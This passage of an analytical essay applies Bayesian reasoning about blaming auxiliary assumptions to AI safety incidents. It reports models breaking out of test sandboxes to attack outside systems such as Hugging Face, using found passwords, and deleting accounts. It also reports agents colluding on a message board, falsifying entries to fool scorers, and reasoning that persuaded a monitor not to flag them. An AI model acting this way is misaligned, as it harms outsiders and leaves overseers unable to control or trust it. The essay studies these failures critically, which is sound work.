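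These results give Anthropic some reason to blame the missing instructions. But Opus 4.7 raised the question of permission in only 1.5 per cent of the replays. When researchers asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's system, it conceded every time that it had no permission. It could have checked this before downloading users' data and deleting an account. A safe model might have overlooked the question once, but it would be less likely to overlook it in almost every replay.

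The internal research model looked better in July because it had stopped unprompted. In September, Anthropic reported replays from the turn at which it had stopped, and the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of them. If each stretch of ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would need about 12 stretches to have an even chance of doing so. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. A developer who counted the original stop as strong evidence for S would be relying on a single run that may have been lucky.

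Other replays were more favourable to this model. Its practice target had shut down during the run, so it could no longer finish its task. When researchers gave it a command for ending such a task without penalty, it used the command in every replay within four turns of discovering the shutdown. The lack of such a command in the original run was therefore a second fault that explained part of the model's conduct.

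The early version of Opus 4.6 had a command for abandoning the task, but it did not work. After accidentally making its own target unreachable, the model tried to abandon the task eight times, which is largely why Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the others. The broken command explains why the model kept running, but not why it used a password it found on a stranger's machine to take control of that machine without ever questioning whether it had permission.

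### Did the model believe it was in a simulation?

The defence of Mythos 5 also depends on the auxiliary assumption that the model believed the systems it attacked were simulated. An open connection does not establish this. Even a sincere belief would not be enough to clear the model, because an unsafe model may be more likely than a safe one to form a convenient belief.

Let B be the proposition that the model believed its targets were simulated. Suppose, for simplicity, that no model attacks unless B is true. With the set-up known to be faulty, s is then the product of two ratios:

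s = [P(B given S false) / P(B given S true)] × [P(E given S false, B true) / P(E given S true, B true)]

The left-hand ratio compares how readily unsafe and safe models form the belief. The right-hand ratio compares how often they attack once they have formed it. The belief clears the model only if both ratios are 1, or if one is far enough below 1 to offset the other.

The internal research model shows how the left-hand ratio can matter. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and when researchers replayed this period, it concluded in 75 per cent of the replays that the internet was simulated. Suppose an unbiased model would have drawn this conclusion from the same evidence 25 per cent of the time. Even if both models behaved identically afterwards, s would be 3, and the probability of a safety claim would fall from a prior of 0.95 to 0.86.

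Several methods can help establish whether a model held such a belief and acted on it. The simplest is to read its reasoning, as Anthropic did in July. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real registry would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that it was in a simulation after all. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar called this account troubling. Casar had asked for evidence from outside the transcripts to rule out the possibility that a model had reached a correct conclusion and then reasoned itself out of it.

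A model's statements are especially weak evidence when they also excuse what it is doing. Anthropic gave the transcript to a monitor, an AI system that looks for dangerous conduct, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. The model's claims about a simulation had persuaded the monitor and had also helped to persuade the company.

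Researchers also tested how the model would read the evidence in other circumstances, by showing each result that Mythos 5 had received to a separate copy of the model without the history of the run. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly treated its evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. Part of this gap may be innocent, because the copies had not seen the operator's assurance that the model had no internet access, and a reasonable agent would give that assurance some weight.

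A better method is to change the model's belief and see whether its behaviour changes. Just before Mythos 5 chose its plan, researchers inserted signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still acted outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent of replays, much as before. If its belief had been guiding it, its behaviour should have changed too.

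When the inserted text stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its belief about whether it was in a simulation therefore made some difference, but the model seems to have treated any remaining chance of a simulation as permission to continue. A safe agent would not need to be certain that the internet was real before it stopped, because even a 10 per cent chance of harming a stranger is a good reason to leave an exercise unfinished.

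Mythos 5 rarely reasoned in this way. In some replays it gave a small chance of real harm, and researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases it retracted this and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7 per cent. Anthropic also found some signs of hidden doubt in the model's internal activity, but regarded this evidence as weak because its tools can produce false descriptions.

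Another possible explanation for the model's conduct is its training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so its models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 used a colleague's credit card and reasoned that this was acceptable in a sandbox. Anthropic also trained the final version without some exercises that teach models to accept failure, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and it now considers this a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of such exercises reasoned with less bias in later tests. This evidence places part of the cause in the model and does not depend on how anyone interprets the incident.

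Anthropic has since asked outside testers to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling a model that it has no access. If the connection is open, telling a model that it has no access is false and can mislead a safe model, but an instruction not to use the internet still applies. A safe model given that instruction would be less likely to attack an outsider, so s would be higher and an attack would be stronger evidence against the safety claim.

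### Estimating s from other models

Anthropic built simulated exercises that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. This came close to measuring how safe and unsafe models behave in a faulty set-up. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malware or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 per cent of runs. The figure was 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 12 per cent for Sonnet 5.

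If unsafe models behave like Mythos 5 and safe ones like Opus 5, s is about 2.6 and a claim with a prior of 0.95 falls to 0.88. If safe models instead behave like Sonnet 5, s is about 6.8 and the claim falls to 0.74. A developer could object that Mythos 5 is an extreme example. If only half the probability of "S is false" belonged to models like it, and the other half to unsafe models that behave like Sonnet 5, s would be about 3.9 and the claim would fall to about 0.83.

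Both ratios in the formula for s seem to exceed 1 when we compare Mythos 5 with the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do serious harm when they reached that conclusion. A false belief about being in a simulation therefore cannot explain the whole difference between the models.

These figures are rough, and s could be higher or lower. An automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates for every model. That can push s towards 1, because a sufficiently misleading scenario will make safe models fail as well as unsafe ones. The models were also right that the scenario was simulated, and those that did serious harm always claimed that it was fake in some way. But nobody has shown that Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 is safe, and if a safe model would almost never take such actions,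 s could be far above 7.

The value of s depends on the scenario as much as on the choice of models. In the hacking challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, Mythos 5 attempted attacks on outsiders 60 times as often as Opus 5, so s for this pair is 60 instead of 2.6, and the posterior is 0.24 instead of 0.88. A developer who wants to use s should therefore measure it in a set-up with the same fault as the original test.

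The seven attacks in Anthropic's four incidents are not enough to calculate the rate. That also requires the total number of runs that had an open connection and gave the model a similar reason to use it, including runs that ended without an attack. Seven attacks in ten such runs would be much worse for the safety claim than seven in a thousand.

### OpenAI's agents

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a program. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated from one another and from the open internet. According to its technical report, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. It then brought in outside advisers to check its main findings.

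Isolation failed differently than in Anthropic's tests. The agents exploited a previously unknown weakness in a service that supplied them with software, rather than finding an open connection to the internet. The auxiliary assumption was true by the sandbox example's definition of isolation, because the agents reached the outside world only by breaking through a barrier.

OpenAI could define isolation more strictly and say that the weakness made the set-up faulty from the start. The formula o(S)/s would then apply, but E would include breaking through the barrier. A safe agent would hardly ever do that, so s would be very large.

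The tasks were a more promising auxiliary to blame. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' conduct with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The investigators found that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led many of them to a message board that other agents had improvised.

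About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board took part in the attack. An early report by Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating, but METR's evidence contradicts this. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to fool the scoring system. The instructions had also made clear that only the specified weakness counted. About 7 per cent of the agents whose records METR examined had falsified some entries. These were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

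Believing that the targets were simulated cannot excuse this conduct, and having an impossible task excuses little of it, because a safe agent could have reported that it was stuck. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack quickly joined in. If a safe agent in their position would have joined one time in ten, s is about 9 and a prior of 0.95 falls to 0.68. At one time in a hundred, s is about 90 and the same prior falls to 0.17.

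This calculation is for one agent and should not be repeated for all 700, because their decisions were far from independent. They shared a message board, and about 95 per cent of those involved were copies of the same research model. Agents on the board also sent each other requests and assignments. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in some cases, so they may have mistaken these messages for legitimate instructions. That would make a safe agent somewhat more likely to join, which would lower s.

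How surprising an attack is also depends on the number of runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If a safe model attacked an outsider in one run out of 10,000, there would be an 86 per cent chance of at least one attack in 20,000 independent runs. The fact that at least one attack happened would then be only weak evidence about S. But we would expect about two attacks from such a model, and 700 would be very hard to explain unless agents readily followed one another into misconduct, which would itself be a safety problem.

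OpenAI also had earlier evidence. In May, an agent whose training task was blocked tried to break into the software service, and by the end of the month other agents had used the service to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, made some repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the relevant events began.

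These warnings should have lowered confidence in both the isolation and the agents. Suppose S had a prior of 0.95 in May, the earlier events divided its odds by 3, and the July attack then divided them by 10. Its probability would be 0.39. A developer who started in July with the original prior would get 0.66, because that calculation leaves out the earlier events.

METR's investigation had limits that bear on s. Its researchers could not query the research model behind most of the attack, so they could not replay its decisions with solvable tasks. They also relied heavily on another OpenAI model to analyse the records, and warned that its summaries might be too charitable to the agents. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

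Anthropic supplied a partial substitute by simulating a simpler version of the incident, again with a task that no model could complete honestly. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in scoring did so in 38 per cent of runs. Not every capable model makes such an attack when given an impossible task, which suggests a high s. Still, Mythos 5 was among the models that never attacked, so good conduct in this simulation does not show that a model is safe elsewhere.

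OpenAI did not treat the weakness in its software as a full explanation. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

### Did the incidents change Anthropic's risk rating?

In the same summer, Anthropic raised its published rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings. The rating had been "very low" in February, and the company's risk report of 14 August raised it to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The change may have been a response to the three incidents the company had just disclosed.

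The dates do not show whether the incidents influenced the rating. The risk report covered the period to 15 July, and Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July, but it published the report three weeks later, which left time for them to affect the rating. The report also disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026), and greater capability could be a reason to raise the rating even without an incident.

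Anthropic gave clearer evidence in its September assessment, where it wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known alignment failures could be. The harm a failure could do is separate from the probability that a model will stay within its scope. A risk rating combines the two, so a move from "very low" to "low" does not show how much Anthropic's confidence in any particular safety claim had fallen.

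## What does it cost to keep blaming the tests?

A developer who blames a failure on the test can keep much of their confidence in the system, but may have to become less confident about other things. If the system passed earlier tests that had the same fault, those passes were weaker evidence of safety than the developer thought. If the developer blames a new fault after every failure, these losses of confidence accumulate, even when each explanation is reasonable on its own.

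### Earlier passes

Most of the calculations so far assume that S and A are independent, so that learning whether the test was sound would not change the probability that the system is safe. A common justification is that a theory and its auxiliaries are about different things, as when the law of gravity is about all matter and an auxiliary is about a single telescope. Strevens objects that this could justify independence only before any evidence comes in. Once scientists have used an apparatus to confirm a theory, they cannot call the apparatus faulty without giving up some support for the theory, as with Prout's hypothesis.

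Suppose a developer gives S a prior of 0.5, and gives a prior of 0.8 to the assumption A that a suite of ten tests is sound. A safe agent passes every test. An unsafe agent passes each test with probability 0.7 if the suite is sound. If the suite is unsound it passes all of them, perhaps because it can tell that it is in a test. The agent passes all ten:

P(ten passes given S true) = 1

P(ten passes given S false) = 0.8 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.2 × 1 = 0.223

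P(S given ten passes) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.223) = 0.82

If the developer then finds that the whole suite was unsound, S returns to 0.5, because an unsafe agent would have passed too. If the developer confirms that the suite was sound, S rises to 0.97. While the developer still has the original doubt about the suite, S cannot rise above 0.83, no matter how many of the suite's tests the agent passes.

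The passes also make S and A dependent. If the agent is safe, the probability that the suite is sound is still 0.8. If the agent is unsafe, that probability falls to about 0.10, because a sound suite would probably have caught it. Overall, the developer's confidence in the suite falls from 0.8 to 0.67, because an unsound suite would produce a perfect record.

Suppose that in an eleventh run the agent attacks a real server. The developer replies that the whole suite was unrealistic, so the agent thought the server was fake. That may well explain the attack, but an agent that could tell it was in a test may also have behaved well in the first ten runs for that reason. If the developer is right about the suite, the ten passes no longer support S, so the odds to divide by s are the even odds from before those passes. The probability of S is then 0.5 if s is 1, and 0.25 if s is 3. A developer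 who still counted the passes as evidence would get 0.82 and 0.60.

The dependence between S and A matters even if nobody knows whether the suite was sound. When r and s are both 1, Dorling's formula, applied to the current probabilities of 0.82 for S and 0.67 for A, gives S a posterior of 0.60. The correct figure is 0.47, because the formula uses a single probability for A, when that probability is 0.8 if the agent is safe and 0.10 if it is not.

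A fault confined to one run lowers S much less. If an engineer left a connection open during only one of the ten runs, the developer can no longer count one pass as evidence, and S falls from 0.82 to 0.81. Blaming a fault therefore commits the developer to a view about which earlier results it affected.

Building the tests separately further limits how far S falls when one turns out to be unsound. If each of the ten tests independently had a 0.8 chance of being sound, an unsafe agent would pass each with probability 0.76. Ten passes would raise S to 0.94, and finding one test unsound would lower it only to 0.92.

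### A new fault after every failure

Suppose next that S has a prior of 0.95 and the agent fails repeatedly. Each time, the developer blames a different auxiliary with a prior of 0.8. With r at 0.1 and s at 1, each failure divides the odds on S by 1 + 0.1 × 4, or 1.4. The second column of the table shows the results, and the other two columns each change one assumption.

| Number of failures | A new fault each time | A new fault each time, but the same rival | One lasting fault |
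|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.40 | less than 0.001 | 0.95 |

One failure lowers the probability of the safety claim by two percentage points, which a developer could reasonably call negligible, but ten such failures leave the claim more likely false than true. Successes in between can make up for these drops. If an unsafe agent passes with probability 0.7, as assumed earlier, a pass in a test the developer knows to be sound multiplies the odds on S by about 1.43, enough to offset one failure.

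That rate may seem generous, and it depends on r staying at 0.1. Dorling assumed that different rival hypotheses explain different failures, but for an AI system one rival may explain them all. Suppose that a tenth of the probability that S is false goes to the hypothesis that the agent puts its task above its limits. Such an agent fails in any set-up as often as a safe agent fails in a faulty one. Other unsafe agents fail only in faulty set-ups, and no more often than a safe agent does.

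For the first failure, r is still 0.1, and the probability of S falls to 0.93 as before. But the failure also raises the probability that the agent is task-driven, given that S is false, from 10 to 36 per cent, so r is 0.36 for the second failure. The value of r keeps rising, and after five failures the probability of S is only 0.06. A developer who estimates r once and reuses it for every later failure ignores the evidence from earlier failures about the rivals to S.

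### One fault behind many failures

The last column of the table looks strange at first, because S recovers as the failures accumulate. Here the developer blames a single fault that was present throughout, such as the open connection in Anthropic's tests. If the failures are otherwise independent, the odds on S after n of them are

o(S) / (sⁿ + rⁿ × o(A))

With the same figures as before, the odds are 19 / (1 + 4 × 0.1ⁿ). They fall from 19 to 13.6 after one failure, rise to 18.3 after two, and then approach 19 again.

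The first failure lowers S because an unsafe agent might have caused it in a sound set-up. A second failure makes that explanation less likely, since r is 0.1 and an unsafe agent would seldom fail twice in a sound set-up. A lasting fault explains both failures more easily. Once the developer is nearly certain of the fault, they can blame it for any number of further failures without changing S, because s is 1 and safe and unsafe agents fail equally often when the fault is present.

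The calculation is sensitive to s. If unsafe agents fail 1.5 times as often as safe ones in the faulty set-up, S falls to 0.91 after one failure, 0.71 after five and 0.25 after ten. A difference in failure rates that is too small to notice in one incident becomes strong evidence over many, provided the failures are separate.

The recovery also disappears if the task-driven agent is among the rivals. A task-driven agent in a sound set-up is as likely to fail repeatedly as a safe agent in a faulty one, so S falls to 0.93 after the first failure and stays there. The developer cannot determine from more runs in the same environment whether the persistent flaw is in the sandbox or in the agent.

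Repairing the fault can make the next failure count afresh, because the old explanation no longer covers it. If the developer gives the repaired set-up a 0.8 chance of being sound, another failure lowers S from 0.95 to 0.93, as the first one did. If the developer is 98 per cent sure that the repair worked, the same failure lowers S to 0.76. A developer who announces a fix can therefore less plausibly blame the set-up for the next failure, as when OpenAI's agents got out again in July after the company had repaired the service they used in May.

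A developer who blames failed tests on a fault in the set-up, but doesn't fix it, can keep using that excuse for later failures. But if safe and unsafe agents behave alike in the faulty set-up, passing the tests isn't evidence of safety either.

### The protective belt

Lakatos judged the defence of a theory by the whole series of changes its defenders make. According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, he held that scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of laws they treat as inviolable and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses they may revise. A separate introduction to his research programmes, also titled *Imre Lakatos*, gives the example of astronomy based on Aristotle. Its core assumptions implied that the planets never reverse direction or vary in speed or distance. Observers regularly saw the opposite, yet astronomers kept the core and blamed the auxiliary hypotheses.

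Lakatos did not object to this in itself. He called a programme progressive if each change to the belt predicted something new and unexpected, and at least some of these predictions came true. He called it degenerating if its changes only explained failures that had already happened. One of his examples in *Methodology of scientific research programmes* was Prout's hypothesis.

The same distinction applies to excuses for AI failures. Suppose one developer blames an open connection and predicts that other models tested in the same environment also reached the internet. Engineers can check, and if the prediction is right, the developer has learned something beyond the original failure. Another developer blames unclear instructions, then a confusing server name, then an unusual prompt, and none of these explanations has a consequence anyone could check. The second defence is degenerating, and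 if each explanation was as probable as in the table, the probability of the safety claim is falling from 0.95 towards 0.40.

Lakatos set no point at which scientists must abandon a degenerating programme, and the Bayesian calculation doesn't set one either. But after each failure, the calculation gives a probability that the safety claim is true, which a developer can compare with the threshold for release.

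### Is an ad hoc explanation a bad one?

People often call an explanation ad hoc if someone introduced it only to save a theory from unwelcome evidence. Howson and Urbach argue that this is no reason to reject it. The hypothesis that Neptune existed was ad hoc in this sense, and it was right. Howson and Urbach accept that many ad hoc explanations are poor, including one from Immanuel Velikovsky. He held that giant comets passing near the earth caused biblical miracles such as the parting of the Red Sea. Such comets should have caused upheavals all over the planet, yet few people had recorded any. Velikovsky replied that the events were so terrible that humanity had repressed the memory.

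This argument was aimed partly at Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories must be open to refutation. In *Howson and Urbach vs Popper*, Forrester (2018) replies that Howson and Urbach misread him. Popper accepted a new auxiliary if it made the whole system easier to test. Proposing a planet in a specified place does that, so Popper did not object to the Neptune hypothesis. His example of a bad auxiliary came from the search for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. When Michelson and Morley found no sign of it, FitzGerald and Lorentz proposed an effect of exactly the size needed to hide it. Popper thought this proposal had no other testable consequences.

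Forrester seems right about Popper, but testability isn't all that matters here. The hypothesis that Vulcan existed was as testable as the hypothesis that Neptune did, but it was false. A brief network error that left no trace may be hard to test for and still be the most probable explanation of an odd result. A testable excuse is useful to a developer's critics because they can find out whether it is true. Until they do, how much they should believe it depends on its prior probability and on how well it predicts the failure.

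*On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2022) proposes dropping the term "ad hoc", since scientists seem to apply it by taste and later data can make an ad hoc hypothesis respectable. The Bayesian account depends little on the term. Gershman, in *How to never be wrong*, treats it as a label for hypotheses with a low prior and a high likelihood, some of which turn out to be good.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Strevens distinguishes between glorious and desperate rescues. In a glorious rescue, the main theory loses little or no probability, and a new auxiliary that few people would have believed before becomes probable. In a desperate rescue, the main theory loses probability and the new auxiliary gains little. Positing Neptune was a glorious rescue of Newton's theory, and positing collective amnesia was a desperate rescue of Velikovsky's. Strevens attributes the difference mainly to the two theories' prior probabilities.

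A high prior was probably not enough, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that the prior was 0.95 for Newton's theory, 0.9 for the assumption that there was no further planet, and 0.001 for a planet in the orbit that Adams and Le Verrier calculated. The refutation alone lowers the probability of Newton's theory to 0.66 and raises the probability of a planet in that orbit only to about 0.007.

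The planet becomes probable because it accounts for the path of Uranus in detail. Suppose that this path was almost certain given Newton's theory and the new planet, but had a probability of 1 in 100,000 under all the other surviving possibilities combined. The probabilities of the planet and of Newton's theory then both rise above 0.99 before anyone has observed the planet. This fits the view of the astronomer John Herschel that the calculations had made the planet's existence almost as certain as seeing it would. The low prior for that one orbit already takes into account that Adams and Le Verrier fitted it to the data.

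The result depends heavily on the figure of 1 in 100,000, and a critic could object that some other law of gravity might have fitted the same path. The telescope observation settled the matter for most people.

Le Verrier used the same method for Mercury, and it failed. Suppose that astronomers gave a probability of 0.8 to Vulcan, 0.15 to some other disturbance compatible with Newton's theory, and 0.05 to the theory being false. Suppose also that each search had an even chance of finding Vulcan if it existed. After five unsuccessful searches, the probability of Vulcan is 0.11, and that of Newton's theory has fallen from 0.95 to 0.78. Further failures to find the planet would bring the theory's probability down towards 0.75. As Vulcan becomes less probable, the blame first placed on it shifts partly to the theory and partly to the other possible disturbances.

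The actual searches were less clear-cut. According to Gershman, many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed. After Einstein published general relativity, r became large because a rival theory now predicted the anomaly without an extra planet.

Nobody could have told the two cases apart by asking whether the new planet was ad hoc or whether the theory deserved its reputation. A developer who suggests that a sandbox has a hidden fault may be in either position. If engineers look where the fault should be and find nothing, some of the blame returns to the agent.

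Some rescues stay in dispute for a long time. The motions of galaxies fit current gravitational theory only if about 90 per cent of a typical galaxy's mass is dark matter, which nobody can see directly. Most physicists accept dark matter, but a minority would rather change the law of gravity for very small accelerations.

### Why believers resist refutation

Gershman argues that resistance to contrary evidence, which psychologists have often regarded as a flaw in human reasoning, can also result from correct Bayesian reasoning. When people begin with a strong belief in the main hypothesis and readily think of auxiliaries that would explain an anomaly, they can remain confident in the hypothesis even if they have no wish to believe it.

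His account requires u, the probability of the anomaly if the main hypothesis is true and the auxiliary false, to be close to 1. He derives this from two habits of thought. People expect only a few of the possible auxiliaries to matter (sparsity), and they expect causes to produce their effects nearly every time (determinism). In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, rather than attributing the failures to chance.

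Sparsity is a weaker explanation for dismissing a first failure than Gershman suggests. Suppose a developer can think of 100 equally likely faults and knows that only one would make a safe agent attack a real server. Even if the developer is certain that a single fault causes everything that goes wrong, u is only 0.01 for the first failure, because they don't yet know which fault it is. Afterwards they do, and they expect the same fault to act again, so u is close to 1 for the next failure. As with the lasting fault, sparsity therefore explains why people dismiss repeated anomalies better than it explains why they dismiss the first.

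Some of Gershman's psychological evidence fits this pattern. People revised a stereotype more when the contradicting traits were spread over many individuals than when they were concentrated in a few, who could be dismissed as exceptions. Similarly, ten failures in one test environment are easier to dismiss than ten failures in ten environments, and the table suggests that this can be reasonable.

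Another experiment changed the auxiliary assumption directly. Volunteers chose between two mines and learned from experience which held more gold. The researchers told some of them that a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced a mine's contents with gold, and told others that a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. The volunteers who had heard about the tycoon learned more from finding rocks, which the tycoon could not have put there, and those who had heard about the bandit learned more from finding gold. Both groups adjusted in the direction that Bayesian reasoning requires, although the volunteers overall were biased towards optimism.

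Gershman concludes that resistance to refutation is not by itself evidence of irrationality, because a perfectly rational person with suitable priors would also resist. He does not conclude that people are rational, since motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings, and experiments have found that people's judgements use both priors and likelihoods without following Bayes' rule exactly. A proper test would measure a person's hypotheses, priors and likelihoods separately, then check the posterior against them. When he wrote, nobody had done this systematically for beliefs about auxiliaries.

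A developer may be rational to keep believing the safety claim after several failures, but a critic can check for probabilities that no choice of priors could make consistent. For example, the developer may call a whole test suite unrealistic and still cite its passes as evidence of safety, or may express full confidence in a repair and then blame the same fault again.

Gershman also argues that attacking someone's central belief rarely persuades them while its protective belt of auxiliary assumptions is intact. He recommends removing the auxiliaries gradually. A critic of a safety claim would therefore establish whether the connection was open and the instructions were clear before arguing about the model's character.

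## Are the priors more than the developer's opinion?

A developer can be consistent and still choose probabilities that protect the safety claim. The philosopher Deborah Mayo raises this objection to Dorling's analysis of the moon's acceleration. His calculation shows what follows from an investigator's opinions. But people who disagree about which hypothesis is false will also disagree about the probabilities, so in her view Duhem's problem becomes one of justifying those probabilities.

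### Choosing numbers to fit a verdict

Dorling's homework problem, as Mayo calls it, starts from a verdict and finds degrees of belief that produce it, and the opposite verdict is just as easy to obtain. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, points out that scientists who held Dorling's degrees of belief with the theory and the auxiliary exchanged would have blamed the theory. The probability of Newton's theory would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.003, and that of the auxiliary only from 0.9 to 0.897.

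The algebra makes her objection stronger. Suppose that T and A are independent, and that someone wants their posteriors to be x and y. Both figures must be above 0, and together they must come to less than 1. Rearranging the formulas gives the ratios that produce this verdict:

r = (y / x) × o(T) / o(A)

s = ((1 − x − y) / x) × o(T)

Any priors other than 0 and 1 can therefore produce any such verdict. Suppose a developer gives S a prior of 0.95 and A a prior of 0.9, and wants to end with S at 0.9 and A at 0.05. The developer needs an r of about 0.12 and an s of about 1.06. A critic with the same priors who wants to end with S at 0.1 and A at 0.8 needs an r of about 17 and an s of 19.

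An outsider can use the same formulas to check a developer's verdict. If the developer says they are still 90 per cent confident in a system, the outsider can work out what values of r and s that confidence requires, and ask whether an unsafe system would produce the failure as rarely as those values imply.

When Dorling exchanged only the priors, most of the blame still fell on the auxiliary, which lost far more probability than the theory. Mayo's reversal also requires exchanging the likelihoods, which raises r from 0.02 to 50 and s from 1 to 50. An s of 50 means that an unknown disturbance of the earth's rotation would be 50 times less likely to produce the observed acceleration if Newton was right than if he was wrong. Astronomers had no reason to believe that, whereas Dorling had physical reasons for his figures. Mayo is right that the calculation's inputs need support from outside it,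 but some inputs have much better support than others.

Mayo also doubts that anyone can supply the likelihoods. Once everyone knows that E happened, its probability is 1, so a Bayesian has to imagine how strongly scientists would have expected it beforehand. Dorling's figures depend on how a typical non-Newtonian would have bet on the size of an effect that nobody had yet discovered. Mayo has no idea what those odds were, and she asks why they should matter to scientists who already know the result. An AI developer can avoid the first difficulty by writing down their expectations before running the test.

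### Rivals nobody has thought of

A prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves 0.1 for the catchall, which covers every rival, including those no astronomer had thought of. Mayo finds such a small probability hard to justify. She cites the philosopher Abner Shimony, who advised giving fairly low priors to the hypotheses under consideration to leave a fairly high probability for all others.

Following this advice would not have changed how much the failure counted against Newton's theory. If the theory had started at 0.5, it would have ended at 0.493, since the failure multiplies its odds by 100/103 whatever they were. More seriously, r depends on how well the unknown theories predict the result. Suppose half of the 0.1 belonged to unknown theories that would produce the right kind of acceleration but match its size only by luck. Then r would be about 0.5, and Newton's theory would end at 0.84.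 If those theories also predicted the size, r would be about 10 and Newton's theory would end at 0.36. General relativity, which does predict the size, was still unknown when Le Verrier was studying Mercury.

Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, treats new theories as an open challenge for Bayesians. One proposal is that a new theory was already part of the old theory's catchall, which covers all the other possibilities. He finds this unsatisfactory because nobody had given the new theory its own prior while it was in the catchall.

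A developer's list of the ways a system might be unsafe is probably incomplete too. Before July 2026, such a list for OpenAI's agents could easily have left out the possibility that hundreds of them would join an attack through a message board they had improvised.

A developer may answer that their staff searched for a rival that predicts the failure and did not find one. Hartmann, Dawid and Sprenger proved in 2015 that a fruitless search can support a hypothesis. They assume that we do not know how many alternatives exist, and that a larger number would make both a fruitless search and the truth of the hypothesis less likely.

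The more thorough a search for rival explanations is, the more a failure to find one supports the safety claim. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the claim is the only adequate explanation of an agent's record, and a 50 per cent chance that it is one of two equally probable explanations. The claim then has a probability of 0.75. If the searchers would miss an existing rival 20 per cent of the time, finding none raises that probability to 0.92. If they would miss it 90 per cent of the time, finding none raises it only to 0.76. Employees who would rather not find a rival are likely to have a miss rate closer to 90 per cent.

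### Lack of evidence for the auxiliary

Mayo distinguishes having positive grounds for thinking that the auxiliary is false from merely lacking the evidence to rule out an error in it. Dorling's calculation can blur the two. She takes the prior of 0.6 to mean that the evidence for the auxiliary was lukewarm. On that reading, the failed prediction shows at most that nobody could yet blame Newton's theory. Dorling's posterior of 0.003 for the auxiliary implies the much stronger claim that something was almost certainly disturbing the earth's rotation, although the calculation rests on no test for such a disturbance.

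A Bayesian can reply that the failed prediction was evidence of a disturbance, because hardly anything else could have produced it. This argument by elimination is only as good as its list of alternatives. If half of the catchall belonged to unknown theories that predicted the acceleration exactly, the probability of the auxiliary would have stayed at 0.6.

In the sandbox example, the probability that the sandbox was isolated fell from 0.8 to 0.13 before anyone had looked for a leak. If a developer wrote in an incident report that the sandbox was found to have leaked, they would be presenting a calculated probability as the result of an inspection.

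A single probability also does not show how much evidence supports it. A developer might give A a prior of 0.6 because nobody had checked the set-up, or because several careful checks had produced mixed results. After a failure, the formula divides the blame the same way in both cases, although the developer who had not checked the set-up has much more left to find out. Hartmann accepts that Bayesianism may fail to represent ignorance, and thinks that such a failure could point to a better theory. Mayo's own account requires a severe test of the auxiliary before anyone blames it, but does not require a verdict on every anomaly, so a developer who followed it could report that the cause was unresolved.

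### How much did Dorling achieve?

The philosopher John Earman agrees with Mayo that the Bayesian approach does not solve Duhem's problem. But Mayo reports that he still calls it a "highly qualified success for Bayesianism" and thinks it represents the problem in an illuminating way. Mayo disagrees even with this, because Duhem had already written that a physicist's conclusion is only as good as the physicist's confidence in the other assumptions, and she doubts that restating this in probabilities adds anything.

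Earman's judgement seems fairer. Duhem's remark doesn't suggest that the theory may survive mainly because its rivals cannot explain the result, even when the auxiliary was more probable than the theory. Dorling saw this only after he varied the numbers.

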